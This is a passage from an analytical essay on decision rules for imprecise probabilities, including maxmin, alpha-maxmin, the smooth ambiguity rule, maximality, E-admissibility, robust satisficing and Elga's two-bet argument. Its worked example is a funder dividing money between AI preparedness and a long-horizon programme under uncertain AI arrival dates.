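Uncertainty aversion means that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Ellsberg's urn holds 90 balls, of which 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion, so the chance of winning a bet on black is anything from 0 to 2/3, and so is the chance of winning a bet on yellow. A player who tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets wins with a probability of exactly 1/3, whatever the proportion. This removes the ambiguity, so someone who dislikes ambiguity should welcome the toss.

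A person's preferences satisfy these two conditions and the ordinary ones exactly when, for some utility scale and some closed, convex set of probability distributions, the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. The theorem doesn't show that anyone ought to have such preferences. A funder who sees nothing attractive in hedging can reject uncertainty aversion and avoid the conclusion.

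The set in the theorem also comes from the person's choices, whereas the funder's set of 0.2 to 0.7 comes from forecasters or models. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer a second reading that fits the funder better, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Under this reading, their conditions support the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald. He thought it generally reasonable when there is no prior distribution (one held before seeing new evidence) or the experimenter does not know it. Wald's criterion uses the losses themselves, whereas minimax regret is based on shortfalls from the best available choice and would put 65% of this budget into preparedness.

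### The least favourable prior

We can also reach the value of 5 by supposing that an opponent chooses *p* from the set and the funder sees it before choosing the best division. At *p* = 0.2 the funder would buy the long-horizon programme and expect 6.4. At *p* = 0.7 they would buy preparedness and expect 7.6. Their expected value is the larger of 8 − 8*p* and 2 + 8*p*, which is smallest when the two are equal. That happens at *p* = 0.375, where the value is 5. Statisticians call this *p* the least favourable prior, because it leaves the funder with the least even when they choose the best division.

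The opponent can hold the funder down to 5, and the funder can guarantee 5 by splitting evenly. These two amounts are always equal, by the minimax theorem from game theory, when the credal set is closed and convex and the funder can divide the budget freely. The maxmin division is therefore always best, or tied for best, under at least one distribution in the set.

But adopting 0.375 as a precise probability would not reproduce maxmin. A funder who did so would be indifferent between all divisions, and the slightest change in the probability would move the whole budget to one cause or the other. The maxmin funder picks the only division whose value doesn't depend on *p*.

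The least favourable prior also shows that imprecision changes the choice in this example only when the set of probabilities contains the switching point. Suppose new evidence narrows the set to 0.45 to 0.7. With more than half the budget in preparedness, the lowest expected value is now 4.4 + 1.2*x*, which is highest at *x* = 1. The maxmin funder therefore puts everything into preparedness, for an expected value of at least 5.6. A precise funder with any probability in the set would do the same. If the set were 0.2 to 0.35, the maxmin funder would put everything into the long-horizon programme.

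Widening a set that already contains the switching point doesn't change the funder's choice. If the funder includes the forecaster who gives early arrival a probability of 0.01, the lowest value when more than half the budget goes to preparedness becomes 7.92 − 5.84*x*. This still falls as *x* rises above one half, so the even split stays best. It would stay best even if the set were the whole interval from 0 to 1. Adding a sceptic therefore doesn't affect this funder's choice, even when it would move an average of the forecasts across the switching point.

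That stability disappears if the funder has to put all the money into one programme. With the original set, the lowest values are 3.6 for preparedness and 2.4 for the long-horizon programme, so the funder chooses preparedness. Adding the sceptic to the set lowers the minimum for preparedness to 2.08, and the funder chooses the long-horizon programme instead. The exact endpoints of a credal set therefore matter much more to a funder who faces an indivisible choice, such as whether to found an institute, than to one who can split the money.

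### Alpha-maxmin

People often, but not always, dislike ambiguity. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) describes an experiment by Fox and Tversky with 90 pedestrians on the Berkeley campus. The pedestrians stated the most they would pay for pairs of complementary bets on the future temperature in two cities, with a prize of $100. On average they offered about $41 for the two bets on San Francisco and $25 for the two on Istanbul, which they knew less well. Other experiments have found people who prefer ambiguous bets, which fits a hypothesis that people like to bet on subjects where they feel competent. A funder who knows a lot about AI might likewise prefer to bet on ambiguous arrival dates.

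Alpha-maxmin, which goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, allows for both reactions. It values an option *f* at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities:

*α* · E_low(*f*) + (1 − *α*) · E_up(*f*)

With *α* = 1 this is maxmin, and with *α* = 0 the funder looks only at the best case. (Some authors put *α* on the highest value, so their 0.3 is 0.7 here.)

The even split has the same expected value under every distribution, so *α* does not affect its value. Putting everything into preparedness is worth 7.6 − 4*α*, and putting everything into the long-horizon programme is worth 6.4 − 4*α*.

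| *α* | Even split | All preparedness | All long-horizon | Best division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | Even split |
| 0.75 | 5 | 4.6 | 3.4 | Even split |
| 0.65 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | Any *x* from 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.6 | 4.4 | All preparedness |
| 0 | 5 | 7.6 | 6.4 | All preparedness |

We need to compare only these three divisions, because the value is linear in *x* on each side of *x* = 0.5. The funder splits the budget evenly when *α* is above 0.65 and puts everything into preparedness when it is below, so lowering *α* from 0.66 to 0.64 would shift half the budget to preparedness.

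When most of the budget is in preparedness, expected value is lowest at the low end of the set, 0.2, and highest at the high end, 0.7. The funder then acts as if the probability were *p* = 0.2*α* + 0.7(1 − *α*), which equals 0.375, the switching point, when *α* = 0.65. So a funder who turned to alpha-maxmin because any single probability seemed arbitrary now has to choose *α*, and near 0.65 that choice affects the allocation as much as choosing a probability would.

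Alpha-maxmin also brings back the sensitivity to outlying forecasts. If *α* is 0.6, a funder with the original set buys only preparedness, but adding the forecaster at 0.01 moves them to an even split. If *α* is 0.5, adding the same forecaster moves the whole budget from preparedness to the long-horizon programme, because the midpoint of the set falls from 0.45 to 0.355. In this example, full maxmin is the version of the rule least sensitive to which forecasters the funder includes.

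Ghirardato and colleagues keep all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion, so a person may like hedging, dislike it, or like it in some cases and dislike it in others. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the preference survives mixing both with every third option, in every proportion. They prove that this happens exactly when the option has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in a certain set, and they take that set to represent the ambiguity the person perceives. The person's other choices determine how much weight each option's lowest expected utility gets. This weight can vary between options, and alpha-maxmin is the special case in which it is the same for all of them.

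### Separating caution from the size of the set

If *α* represents a funder's caution and the credal set represents the extent of their ignorance, we can't separate the two from the funder's choices alone. Suppose one funder has *α* = 0.75 and a credal set in which *p*, the probability of early arrival, ranges from 0.2 to 0.7. If a grant does better the likelier early arrival is, this funder values it as if *p* were 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.325. If a grant does worse the likelier early arrival is, they value it as if *p* were 0.575. A second funder who uses plain maxmin with a set from 0.325 to 0.575 would agree with the first about every grant whose value depends only on whether arrival is early or late, even though the first is moderately cautious about a wide set and the second is extremely cautious about a narrow one.

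Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020) show in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* that if someone's choices fit both a weight *α*₁ above one half and a higher weight *α*₂, the set that goes with *α*₁ must be an enlarged version of the set that goes with *α*₂. For a single event, where the sets are intervals of probabilities, their result implies that the two intervals share a midpoint and that the first is (2*α*₂ − 1)/(2*α*₁ − 1) times as long as the second. With weights of 0.75 and 1 this ratio is 2, which matches the two funders, whose intervals have lengths of 0.5 and 0.25.

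The same problem undermines an earlier set of axioms. In the 2004 journal version of their paper, Ghirardato and colleagues characterised alpha-maxmin by assuming that the rule uses the set of probabilities that unambiguous preferences reveal. Frick and colleagues report later work showing that, with finitely many states, this assumption allows only *α* = 1, *α* = 0 or a precise probability. The example of the two funders suggests why, since the preferences of the funder with *α* = 0.75 reveal the narrower set, and relative to that set this funder simply follows maxmin.

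Frick and colleagues reply by modelling the person with two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons that the person finds uncontroversial, and it may leave many pairs of options unranked. The second is the person's complete ranking when forced to choose. One option is uncontroversially at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, so the first ranking identifies the set. The forced choices then identify *α*. One might discover the uncontroversial comparisons by charging a small fee for the right to revise a choice later, since a confident person would not pay.

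Frick and colleagues' main axiom connects the two rankings. One option is more secure than another if it uncontroversially beats every certain payoff that the other uncontroversially beats. It has more potential if every certain payoff that uncontroversially beats it also uncontroversially beats the other. When one option is both more secure and has more potential, the axiom requires the person to choose it. They show that this axiom, with the other standard conditions, yields alpha-maxmin and determines *α* uniquely whenever the set has more than one member.

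This reply seems good enough for a funder who has built a credal set from forecasts or models. They know their set before making any grants, so *α* has a definite meaning. But the axiom is open to doubt. Preparedness ranges from 3.6 to 7.6 and the long-horizon programme from 2.4 to 6.4, so preparedness is both more secure and has more potential. The axiom therefore requires a funder who must buy one whole programme to choose preparedness, whatever their *α*. At *p* = 0.2, though, the long-horizon programme is worth 6.4 and preparedness only 3.6. The axiom compares only the two ranges, and ignores that the same *p* can be bad for one programme and good for the other. A funder who thinks this matters has a reason to reject the axiom, and with it the rule.

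### The smooth rule

The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 whose answers change gradually. The funder first gives each distribution in the set a second-order probability *μ*(*p*), which is the probability that it is the right one. They then apply an increasing function *φ* to the expected value under each distribution and average the results:

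Σ *μ*(*p*) · *φ*(V(*x*, *p*))

If *φ* is a straight line, the smooth rule reduces to expected utility with the average probability. If *φ* flattens as values rise, a loss under one distribution counts for more than an equal gain under another, so the funder is averse to ambiguity.

Suppose the funder puts a second-order probability of one half on *p* = 0.2 and one half on *p* = 0.7, and *φ* is the natural logarithm. They then maximise

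½ ln(6.4 − 2.8*x*) + ½ ln(2.4 + 5.2*x*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5.2(6.4 − 2.8*x*) = 2.8(2.4 + 5.2*x*), so *x* = 26.56/29.12, or about 0.91. The funder puts 91% of the budget into preparedness and keeps a small hedge. The hedge adds little, since under this rule the 91% division is as good as a certain 5.24, compared with 5.23 for putting everything into preparedness.

The axioms assume that the person maximises expected utility in two separate settings: lotteries with known odds, and bets on which probability distribution is right. A consistency condition links these bets to ordinary options by treating a grant as a bet that pays its expected utility under whichever distribution is right. This makes sense for an urn, because someone can count the balls afterwards and settle the bet. It is harder to see how anyone could settle a bet on whether the right probability of early arrival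 had been 0.2 or 0.7, since transformative AI arrives only once.

People who favour credal sets will object to the second-order probabilities for the reason DiGiovanni gave against weighting distributions. If the funder has no grounds for choosing one probability, they may have no grounds for choosing weights either. The allocation also depends heavily on the weights. With a weight *w* on *p* = 0.7, the logarithmic rule gives preparedness a share *x* = (40*w* − 6.72)/14.56 of the budget, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Lowering *w* from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts that share from 91% to 64%, and lowering it to 0.3 cuts it to 36%. The change is more gradual than the jump a precise funder makes, but a funder who cannot choose between weights of 0.3 and 0.5 still cannot say how to spend more than half the budget.

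The objection depends on what the set represents. If the two probabilities come from two curves for AI progress, and the funder is unsure which curve progress will follow, a second-order probability at least has a clear meaning, because it is the probability that progress follows a given curve. If they express a belief that is itself unspecific, no member of the set is the correct one, so the funder has nothing to assign second-order probabilities to.

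Someone who accepts second-order probabilities has the opposite objection to the smooth rule. A funder who gives 0.2 and 0.7 equal weight has an overall probability of 0.45, and would maximise expected utility by putting everything into preparedness. Lewis would see no reason to do otherwise. The smooth rule therefore suits only a funder who can weight the distributions but still cares how far apart they are.

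The funder chooses both the strength and the form of this aversion. With a logarithmic *φ*, the hedge depends on background value, because adding 100 to every outcome would move the whole budget to preparedness. Such additions do not change the allocation under maxmin, alpha-maxmin, or a smooth rule with an exponential *φ*.

### A precedent in climate economics

Climate economists have faced a similar problem for longer. Governments want definite recommendations, such as a figure for the social cost of carbon, but scientists' estimates of the harm from emissions are still uncertain. Heal and Millner (2015) accept that the recommendations are necessary but think the models behind them should try to capture the full scope of the uncertainty. Expected utility, the default method in economics, requires analysts to supply a single probability distribution.

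Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, applied the smooth rule instead. They began with a model of a single decision and found that greater aversion to ambiguity can raise or lower the best level of emissions cuts, depending on the details of the model.

The same thing happens in the two-programme example. The table below gives the share that goes to preparedness under the smooth rule with *φ*(*v*) = *v*^(1−*k*)/(1 − *k*), or *φ*(*v*) = log *v* when *k* = 1. A higher *k* means more aversion.

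| Ambiguity aversion *k* | Weight of 0.5 on *p* = 0.7 | Weight of 0.3 on *p* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 91% | 36% |
| 2 | 70% | 43% |
| 10 | 54% | 49% |

In the first column the average probability is 0.45, so a funder who doesn't mind ambiguity spends everything on preparedness, and growing aversion to ambiguity reduces preparedness's share. In the second column the average is 0.35, and growing aversion increases that share. Both columns approach the even split, which is the maxmin answer. Ambiguity aversion can therefore raise or lower a funder's spending on preparedness, and knowing only that a funder is averse isn't enough to predict which.

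Millner and colleagues then turned to decisions over time, using a well-known model of the economy and the climate (DICE, according to the published version, *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy*). They calculated the value of emissions cuts under mitigation policies of the kind governments consider, rather than solving for the best policy. The cuts became more valuable as ambiguity aversion rose. In some plausible cases this extra value, which they call an ambiguity premium, was very large, and ambiguity aversion affected welfare about as much as other parameters that economists have studied much more.

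The study shows that a rule from decision theory can work inside a full policy model and change its conclusions, but not that the premium would be large for AI. If we apply the same fixed-policy comparison to the two programmes, with equal weights on 0.2 and 0.7, the whole preparedness programme is worth 1.2 more per unit than the whole long-horizon programme to a funder who doesn't mind ambiguity. With the logarithm, the difference is 1.31, so the premium is only about 0.11. It is small because both programmes are ambiguous and their values vary by the same amount, 4. A large premium requires one option to do much better than the other under the distributions that the funder fears most.

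### Is maxmin too pessimistic?

The even split looks cautious beside the smooth rule's 91%. Critics of maxmin say that it bases the whole decision on the least favourable distribution, however far-fetched. The next table shows what each division is worth if a given probability turns out to be the right one to use.

| Share to preparedness | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.375 | *p* = 0.45 | *p* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
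| 0 | 6.4 | 5 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.91 | 3.85 | 5 | 5.49 | 7.14 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 5 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

At a probability of 0.45, the even split gives up 0.6 out of a possible 5.6, or about 11%. At 0.7 it gives up 2.6 out of 7.6, or about 34%. Greenblatt's worry that people who act on intervals will achieve less is right at these probabilities, and the losses are not small. At 0.2 the even split beats the all-preparedness budget by 1.4. Over many unrelated decisions, a funder with good best guesses could expect the bolder policy to do better overall. That argument is weaker here because a single arrival date will determine the outcome of all the grants.

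The charge is also slightly misdirected if it means that a maxmin funder expects the worst date. They worry about late arrival when most of the money is in preparedness, and about early arrival when most of it is in the long-horizon programme. Dividing the money between the two removes both worries, and the least favourable prior of 0.375 lies well inside the set.

The charge is much stronger when the funder can't divide the money. Suppose they must put everything into preparedness, the long-horizon programme or the programme that yields a certain 3.7. Maxmin selects the certain 3.7, although preparedness is better at every *p* above 0.2125, which covers 97.5% of the interval. At every *p*, either preparedness or the long-horizon programme is worth at least 5, so the funder has chosen something that isn't the best choice under any distribution in their set. They could avoid this by tossing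 a coin between those two programmes, which has an expected value of 5 whatever *p* is. But once the coin had landed, they would again hold a single ambiguous programme and would prefer the certain 3.7.

Even when the funder can divide the money, hedging can lead them to spend less on a programme because it has become more effective. A precise funder would never do this. Suppose a breakthrough doubles what preparedness achieves if arrival is early, from 10 to 20 per unit. The maxmin funder sets 20*x* equal to 8 − 6*x*, which gives *x* = 8/26, so the share of preparedness falls from 50% to 31%. The funder can reply that preparedness is insurance, and that they need less cover when the policy pays out twice as much. The guaranteed value also rises, from 5 to 6.15. But if the early value rises past 24, the switching point drops below 0.2 and the whole budget goes to preparedness. The insurance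 analogy doesn't explain why spending that had been falling as preparedness improved would jump to 100%.

Ghirardato and colleagues conclude that maxmin does represent extreme aversion to ambiguity, which others had disputed. In their framework, nobody who perceives the same ambiguity is more averse to it than someone who uses maxmin. This conclusion takes the set of distributions as given, but the case for using maxmin depends heavily on what the funder includes. If the set contains every distribution that anyone has proposed, any one of them can rule out an indivisible grant. If it contains only distributions that the funder would defend after weighing the forecasters' evidence, acting on the least favourable one is much easier to justify. A funder who finds maxmin too cautious can lower *α*, but in this example narrowing the interval towards its midpoint has the same effect, and the funder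 can support a narrower interval with evidence about AI.

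## What if the rules only say which options are forbidden?

Maxmin, alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule rank every division of a budget, even when one programme is better under some distributions in the credal set and worse under others. Other rules rank two options only when the same one is better under every distribution. They forbid some options and leave the funder free to choose among the rest. These rules suit a funder who has suspended judgement between two causes, but they can permit nearly every option.

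### Maximality and E-admissibility

Maximality forbids an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set *P*. It permits *f* when

there is no available *g* with E_p(*g*) > E_p(*f*) for every *p* in *P*

E-admissibility, which comes from Isaac Levi, is stricter. It permits *f* only if *f* is best, or tied for best, under at least one distribution:

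there is a *p* in *P* with E_p(*f*) ≥ E_p(*g*) for every available *g*

If an option is best under some distribution, no rival is better under every distribution, so maximality permits everything that E-admissibility permits. With only two options, the rules always agree. Papers name the rules differently. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) calls E-admissibility the liberal rule, while *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) uses "liberal" for maximality.

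In the two-programme example, moving money to AI preparedness lowers expected value at some probabilities in the funder's set and raises it at others. So no division beats another under every distribution, and maximality permits them all. E-admissibility also permits them all, but only because they have the same expected value when the probability is 0.375, the switching point.

That tie breaks if running both programmes at once uses up 0.1 per unit in overheads, so that an even split is worth 4.9 whatever the arrival date. E-admissibility then forbids the split, because at every *p* one of the two whole programmes is worth at least 5. Maximality permits it, because preparedness is worth less than the split when *p* is below 0.3625 and the long-horizon programme is worth less than the split when *p* is above 0.3875. The rules would agree again if the funder counted a coin toss between the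 whole programmes as an option, since the toss has an expected value of 5 at every *p* and so beats the split. In general, the rules agree when the credal set is closed and convex and the funder is willing to choose by lottery.

Convexity matters more here than it did for buying and selling prices. If the set contained only the forecasters' probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, without their averages, E-admissibility would forbid every split even with no overheads, while maximality would permit them all.

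Mogensen prefers maximality, partly because E-admissibility does not reduce to comparisons between pairs. E-admissibility permits the costly split when the alternative is either whole programme alone, but not when both are available. He also argues that E-admissibility rules out a reasonable kind of ambiguity aversion. The costly split supports this better than his own example, the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn, because each of those choices is between two bets and the rules agree when there are only two options. A funder who chooses the split gives up 0.1 to avoid ambiguity by guaranteeing a result, and E-admissibility would forbid this however small the sacrifice. On the other hand, the split is not the best option under any distribution in the set, which is a serious objection for someone who thinks that choices should follow from beliefs.

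### Cluelessness about causes

Greaves distinguishes two ways of being ignorant about the consequences of an action. Helping someone across a road delays other people by a few seconds, which may change which children they conceive and therefore much of later history. But for every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves thinks we should give such stories equal probability, so that they cancel out in the expected value. She calls this "simple" cluelessness and considers it harmless.

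Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be much better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Saving children's lives may make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

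Mogensen uses this idea to challenge rankings of charities. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell put the malaria charity's cost for an outcome as good as saving a young child's life at between $757 and $3,197. The choice looks easy, but his argument against a required preference has three steps:

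- Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects. By Nick Bostrom's estimate, cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, so a tiny effect on that risk would swamp the direct benefits.
- The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a reasonable credal set contains at least one distribution that favours Make-A-Wish.
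- Maximality requires a preference only when every distribution agrees.

A donor who cares only about doing the most good may therefore give to either charity. Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities, and doubts that work aimed directly at the far future would be an exception, because there is so little evidence that such work succeeds.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which he says he cannot prove. Nobody has a good general account of how wide a credal set should be, so he appeals to intuition. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them while also giving serious weight to the long run and accounting for how little we know.

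The choice of rule could also matter. Suppose a distribution favours Make-A-Wish over bednets because it assigns a high probability to bednets causing harmful population growth. Under that distribution, family planning would presumably do more good than Make-A-Wish. If every distribution that favoured Make-A-Wish over bednets also favoured some better-targeted charity over Make-A-Wish, E-admissibility would forbid Make-A-Wish. Maximality would still permit it unless a single charity beat it under every distribution. Mogensen isn't sure that suitable alternatives exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have failed or done harm.

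Greaves is more hesitant about how much this matters. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children also involves reasons that can't be weighed against each other, and most people just use their judgement. She leaves open whether donors are right to feel that charity is different.

### Are arrival dates as bad?

A funder comparing AI preparedness with a long-horizon programme has reasons on both sides too. Fast progress on benchmarks favours preparedness, the expert panel's median of 2050 favours the long-horizon programme, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. But the evidence still excludes a lot. Even if it only places the probability of early arrival between 0.2 and 0.7, many comparisons have the same result throughout that interval.

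Let *a* be the advantage of preparedness if arrival is early and *b* the advantage of the long-horizon programme if it is late. The switching point is *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is more than 4 times *b*, the switching point is below 0.2 and preparedness is better under every distribution. If *a* is less than 3/7 of *b*, the switching point is above 0.7 and the long-horizon programme is better under every distribution. Maximality leaves the choice open only when *a*/*b* is between 3/7 and 4. In the example, *a* is 10 and *b* is 6, so *a*/*b* is about 1.7. If preparedness were worth 30 per unit in the early case, *a*/*b* would be 5 and maximality would require the funder to spend everything on preparedness.

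Maximality also forbids choosing a programme if another in the same cause has a higher expected value under every distribution. Suppose the first preparedness programme is worth 10 if arrival is early and 2 if it is late, and a second is worth 8 and 1.6. The first is better in both cases, so it has the higher expected value whatever the probability of early arrival. Someone who can't rank causes may therefore still be able to rank most of the applicants within them.

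New evidence can also shrink the set of arrival dates, because AI progress produces data every year, but nobody will observe whether a bednet changed the risk of extinction.

Uncertainty about the values in the table can also prevent a ranking. The table gives preparedness a value of 10 if AI arrives early, but a real funder would have to estimate that number. Safety work might prevent a catastrophe, or it might speed up AI development or give false reassurance. Suppose the funder could say only that the value is between −5 and 20. Even with a precise probability of 0.7 for early arrival, the expected value of preparedness could be anywhere from −2.9 to 14.6, against 2.4 for the long-horizon programme. Maximality would permit either, and no forecast of the date would help much. Mogensen's conclusion therefore carries over to a funder who counts effects on the far future, but mostly because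 of doubt about what the grants achieve. A funder who counts only the next few decades is much more likely to be able to rank the options.

As with epsilon-contamination, a small change to the edge of the set can change which divisions are permitted. Maximality permits every division when the interval is 0.37 to 0.7, but only preparedness when it is 0.38 to 0.7. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this sensitivity in maximality because there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible distributions, and the outliers near the edge are the most likely to move in or out of the set.

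### Choosing what is good enough

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise the same complaint as Lewis, that a single distribution can block a ranking that all the others support. They examine an alternative called robust satisficing. It comes from Robust Decision Making, a method for long-term policy that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. In one application, analysts compared carbon taxes with technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions and looked for policies that did fairly well in most of them.

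To apply the rule to a credal set, the funder chooses a threshold for a satisfactory expected value, measures the share of the set in which each option reaches it, and picks the option with the largest share. With a threshold of 4, preparedness is good enough when 2 + 8*p* ≥ 4, which holds for *p* from 0.25 to 0.7, or 90% of the interval. The long-horizon programme is good enough for *p* up to 0.5, or 60% of the interval. The even split is worth 5 throughout, so it is good enough on 100% of the interval.

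| Threshold | All preparedness | All long-horizon | Even split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% | 100% |
| 5.5 | 52.5% | 22.5% | 0% |

The rule narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it. At a threshold of 4, any division that gives preparedness between about 31% and 86% of the budget is good enough under every distribution. But raising the threshold from 5 to just above 5 moves the funder from an even split to spending everything on preparedness. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RAND work on how to set the threshold.

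They also ask why anyone should count the distributions under which an option is good enough, rather than those under which it is best. Martin Starr's older "domain criterion" counts those under which it is best, and by that measure preparedness would beat the long-horizon programme by 65% to 35%. They answer by comparing distributions to voters. When voters can name only one favourite, two similar candidates can split their support and lose to a less popular third.

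The two-programme example can show the same fault if we add a second preparedness programme, worth 10.9 if arrival is early and 0.95 if it is late, and require the funder to buy one whole programme. The two preparedness programmes are then each best over about 32% or 33% of the interval, so the long-horizon programme wins with 35%. With a satisfactory level of 4, the original preparedness programme still leads with 90%, the new one gets 79%, and the long-horizon programme gets 60%.

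A deeper worry is that measuring shares of the interval treats equal lengths as equally important, which looks like a uniform probability over *p*. It is then open to the same objections as the second-order probabilities in the smooth rule. One is that a funder who accepted such probabilities could just use the average value of *p*, here 0.45, and buy preparedness.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that funders whose belief is itself unspecific can reply that no member of their credal set is the correct one, so a measure of the set's size isn't a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this will persuade, and researchers who use the method often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one to find.

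The reply also lacks a reason for measuring length in *p* rather than in odds. Odds describe the same beliefs and run from 0.25 to about 2.33. On that scale, the long-horizon programme reaches the threshold of 4 over only 36% of the set instead of 60%. The even split reaches it over all of the set on either scale. Robust satisficing is therefore easiest to defend when some option is good enough under every distribution, because the funder then doesn't need to compare the sizes of parts of the set.

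### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no decision rule can make imprecise probabilities defensible. Suppose someone offers the funder two bets on early arrival, one right after the other. Bet A loses 10 if arrival is early and otherwise wins 15. Bet B wins 15 if arrival is early and otherwise loses 10. The funder knows from the start that both offers are coming, gets no new evidence between them, and cares only about the total payoff.

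| Plan | Early | Late | Best when *p* is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept neither | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Accept A only | −10 | 15 | 0.4 or less |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept B only | 15 | −10 | 0.6 or more |

Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p*, which runs from 10 down to −2.5 as *p* goes from 0.2 to 0.7. Bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10, which runs from −5 to 7.5. A maxmin funder who considers each bet alone rejects both, since each could have a negative expected value. Maximality permits rejecting each one. Yet accepting both would have gained 5 for certain. A funder with a precise probability never rejects both, because any *p* is below 0.6, which makes A attractive, or above 0.4, which makes B attractive.

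Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would reject both, and that the available repairs fail. One repair is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, here 0.45. He objects that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is equally strange for that evidence to determine an exact betting price. The philosopher Sarah Moss pointed out that people who follow the midpoint rule do not always bet like someone with a precise probability. Elga agreed and added that this makes the rule look worse.

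Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to transformative AI arriving by 2035, from 2036 to 2050, and later or never. Their forecasts are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The midpoints of the ranges for the three outcomes are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.3, so someone who bets at the midpoints would pay up to $1.20 for three tickets, one on each outcome. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so they could lose $0.20 whatever happens.

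In another repair, rejecting Bet A narrows the funder's beliefs to the range that justified the rejection, so that they will accept Bet B. Elga replies that choosing to wear a raincoat is no evidence of rain. The remaining repairs either require the funder to stick to a plan or treat a sequence of choices as irrational even though each choice in it is permissible. Elga answers both with the example of Sally, who has rejected Bet A and is now considering Bet B. Her possible gains and losses from B are the same as if nobody had ever offered her A. He asks how, if she cares only about money, the earlier offer could change what is rational for her now.

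The argument has had some influence on donors. Vasco Grilo, who shared the paper in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title, agrees with Elga. He therefore sets aside an argument, which relies on imprecise probabilities, that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action.

### Looking ahead to the second bet

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the version of this reply given by Bradley and Steele and several others. In this version, a maxmin funder should work backwards from the second bet. If they have accepted A, accepting B guarantees 5, while rejecting it leaves them with only A, which could be worth as little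 as −2.5, so they will accept. If they have rejected A, accepting B could be worth −5 and rejecting it is worth 0, so they will reject. At the start, they are therefore choosing between both bets and neither, so they accept A, then B, and gain 5.

A maxmin funder has a reason to treat Bet B differently after accepting Bet A, because B then removes a risk, whereas B on its own creates one. Sally's case therefore doesn't count against this reply.

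Under maximality, by contrast, a funder cannot plan around their next choice, because the rule doesn't determine it. After accepting A, they may accept B, but they may also reject it, because rejecting it is better at *p* = 0.2, where A alone is worth 10. After rejecting A, they may also accept or reject B.

Mahtani thinks the maxmin reply fails too. She argues that unstable betting is a mark of imprecise belief. A person who is asked whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets may say yes, but could easily have said no on the same evidence. People with imprecise probabilities waver in the same way over bets within their range, and may answer differently five minutes later. If so, they can't predict their response to Bet B, so they can't work backwards from it. A defender of imprecision has to explain why choices that are usually unstable would be consistent in the two-bet case. She thinks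 the planning and sequence proposals could explain this, provided their defenders can also answer Elga's objection about Sally.

This seems right about people but less so about institutions. A foundation can write maxmin into its procedures and predict its own decisions fairly well. But it would then be committed to exact prices, such as paying at most 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if transformative AI arrives early. That is close to the precision that Elga found suspicious in the midpoint rule.

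Moss offers a different defence, comparing imprecise belief to a moral dilemma in which a person may act on one reasonable view, then change their mind and act on another. Rejecting A and then B could be understandable if the person had really changed their mind in between. Elga's case excludes such a change of mind, but a foundation might have one if its staff change between two decisions.

### Does avoiding waste require a precise probability?

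A theorem from statistics seems to support Elga. Abraham Wald's complete-class theorem says that, under certain conditions, any plan that no other plan beats in every state of the world maximises expected utility under some probability distribution. In the two-bet case, each plan is a point on a graph, with its value if arrival is early on one axis and its value if arrival is late on the other. Together with lotteries between plans, these points fill a convex shape. If nothing lies above and to the right of a plan, a straight line can touch the shape at that plan with no part of the shape above the line, and the line's slope gives a value of *p* for which the plan maximises expected utility. Accepting both bets does so for any *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, but there is no *p* for which accepting neither does.

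So a funder who never wastes value acts as if they had a precise probability, but the theorem does not determine which one. It is as consistent with a *p* of 0.01 as with 0.45, and anyone could infer the number from a plan they had chosen for other reasons.

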